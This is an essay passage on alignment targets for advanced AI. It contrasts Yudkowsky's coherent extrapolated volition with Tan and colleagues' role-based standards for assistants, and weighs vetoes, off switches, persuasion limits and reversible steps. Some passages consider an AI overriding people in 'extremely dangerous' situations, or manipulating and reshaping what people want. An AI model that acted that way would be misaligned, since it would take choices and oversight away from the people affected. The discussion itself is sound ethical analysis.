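CEV differs from VarAI because Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to destroy coherence more easily than agreement creates it, so strong objections from the zealot's victims would count for more than they do in a sum. Arbital uses the same idea to reassure animal-rights activists. Most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small minority that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. This works if nobody intensely wishes to do harm and the minority is large enough to affect the result. Ada is one person in eight billion, so she may be too small a minority. Yudkowsky also decided that the coherence rules might not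 belong in the starting procedure at all.

He also considered a bill of rights and guessed that the system would eventually adopt one, but he refused to write it himself because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten. His modesty is admirable, but leaving out rights is also a decision, and it mainly harms unpopular people. Courts made mistakes about patients' rights for a long time, but Mrs. Candura was still better off with a right to refuse surgery than she would have been if the public had voted on whether to amputate her leg.

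### An assistant's duties

Some researchers would give up the search for a person's ideal preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that an AI might sometimes act on what people would want if they were better informed or had thought harder, but they regard this as only a partial solution. If someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, her new preferences may be neither better nor worse informed than her old ones, so information can't determine which the AI should serve. Tan and colleagues also think it is far from clear how to put CEV into practice.

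Tan and colleagues propose that an AI follow standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user values. When a choice is hard, it should help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It should let the user's values change without manipulating them, and respect other people's interests. The researchers argue that developers already do something like this when they train language models on human ratings. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they personally want it.

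If Fred asks such an assistant to help him kill Steve, it would refuse and might try to talk him out of it. It wouldn't need to claim that Fred's volition excludes the murder. The law usually handles harmful choices the same way, by openly limiting what others may do for a person and leaving his wishes as they are.

Tan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, with different standards for different systems. They think this is more realistic than a single AI that serves all humanity impartially, because nobody who is likely to be able to build one has an incentive to do so. They expect people to agree more easily on rules of conduct than on how to compare everyone's preferences. If people can't agree, designers could use the standards those people would hypothetically agree to. This reintroduces a hypothetical choice, but the choice is a bargain between people roughly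 as they are, rather than what they would want after fifty years of moral growth.

The ancient Greeks are also a problem for this proposal. Their idea of a good assistant would have drawn on their experience of slaves, who would have been excluded from the negotiations. Tan and colleagues want systems that adapt as norms and institutions change, and they note that many existing norms are oppressive. But they rely on people to improve the norms, which can take centuries.

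*On the formal definition of alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, contains an even stricter proposal. The AI gives the user an accurate picture of the world and makes plans based on her current values, which only she can change. A critic replied that the proposal allows the AI to override people in "extremely dangerous" situations. To apply that exception, AI advisers have to predict outcomes on people's behalf, which brings back some of the extrapolation the proposal was supposed to exclude. The exception may still be reasonable, but unless someone defines the danger in advance, it could grow to cover any choice the AI expects people to regret.

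### Why CEV should not come first

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend CEV for a first attempt at advanced AI either. Arbital describes it as a strange goal that refers to itself, and says even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated, value-laden terms. Developers might first have to build an AI that reliably understands what they mean, and then tell it in words to carry out CEV. They are unlikely to get all this right the first time they build something smarter than themselves.

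The article recommends starting with a "Task AGI", which would carry out limited tasks that people give it. Its builders could use it for one relatively simple action that removes the immediate danger from other AI projects. People could agree in advance to try CEV next. The advice assumes that human-level AI is at most about twenty years away. According to the article, CEV would make a good first target only if developers had much more time than that and CEV turned out to be simpler than it now seems.

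Cederborg replies that building a limited AI first doesn't make it safe to postpone studying CEV. He imagines that the United Nations Security Council controls such an AI. Its members have agreed on what to build next and want to check the plan for hidden problems. If a hostile political movement looks likely to take power in one of the five countries with a veto, the current leaders may launch the new system before they finish checking, because they might never get another chance. The limited AI might also not help much with the checking, since it couldn't identify goals that are bad for people unless somebody had already worked out which ones are. Other researchers think it more urgent to study AIs that follow instructions, since developers are more likely to build those first, but both kinds of work seem worth doing.

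### Vetoes, short distances and reversible steps

The programmers in Yudkowsky's plan may stop the system but not direct it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they dislike the result, they may try another definition, but he would allow them about three attempts, so that they can't keep trying until they get the future they personally prefer. At some point they must start the AI irrevocably and give up any special role.

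This veto belongs to the programmers, or to a judge they appoint, and it ends when the system starts. The commission's model act gives a patient a more useful right, to object to a decision that affects her when it is made. An AI could give everyone a similar right over what it does to them. Ada, if awake, could then refuse a transfusion whatever the system predicted about her future opinions. Such a right would answer much of Cederborg's objection.

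But it is often unclear whose decision something is. If an AI proposes to dam a river, thousands of people have a claim to be heard, and giving each of them a veto would stop nearly everything, including projects that would save other people's lives. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting some vetoes to reasonable objections, such as a writer's objection to an AI copying her work, even if most users want the AI to copy it. That is workable, though someone has to judge which objections are reasonable. Vetoes also favor leaving things as they are, which can be the worst option, as it would be for Margo with pneumonia.

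A limit on distance would keep an AI to proposals that people would readily accept after an explanation. Developers can test this limit directly by having someone explain a proposal and seeing whether people accept it. But a very persuasive AI could win ready agreement to almost anything. Carlsmith discusses a possible safeguard, which is to distrust any method of persuasion that would have worked equally well for a different conclusion. He notes that this test isn't perfect, because people would have become just as attached to a different home town or family. It might still catch the crudest manipulation, and developers could also have the proposal's opponents explain it.

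This limit would prevent an AI from acting on a moral discovery that nobody was ready for. In 1800, an AI under this limit could not have freed slaves against slaveholders' wishes merely because the slaveholders' wiser selves would have agreed. But the slaves already wanted freedom. An AI that considered everyone's present wishes, and allowed nobody to own anybody else, would have had enough reason to free them. Present wishes are less help when the victims can't speak, as with the caged chimpanzees on Yudkowsky's list.

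The third safeguard is to take steps that people can undo. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would provide "emergency first aid" and give humanity time to grow up, without trying to find the best possible future. A measure that expires unless people renew it would fit that aim better than a system that nobody can stop. Reversibility has limits, though, because people may adapt to a change, or the AI may alter what they want, until nobody asks to go back. Setting a review date beforehand and recording what people thought at the start would help.

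Some decisions have no reversible option. If Ada is unconscious and bleeding, both death and, from her point of view, a transfusion would be irreversible. An AI advising her brother could not put off the choice until she had studied the doctrine. It could tell him about any blood-free treatment he hadn't heard of or, if there was none, remind him what she had told her surgeons.
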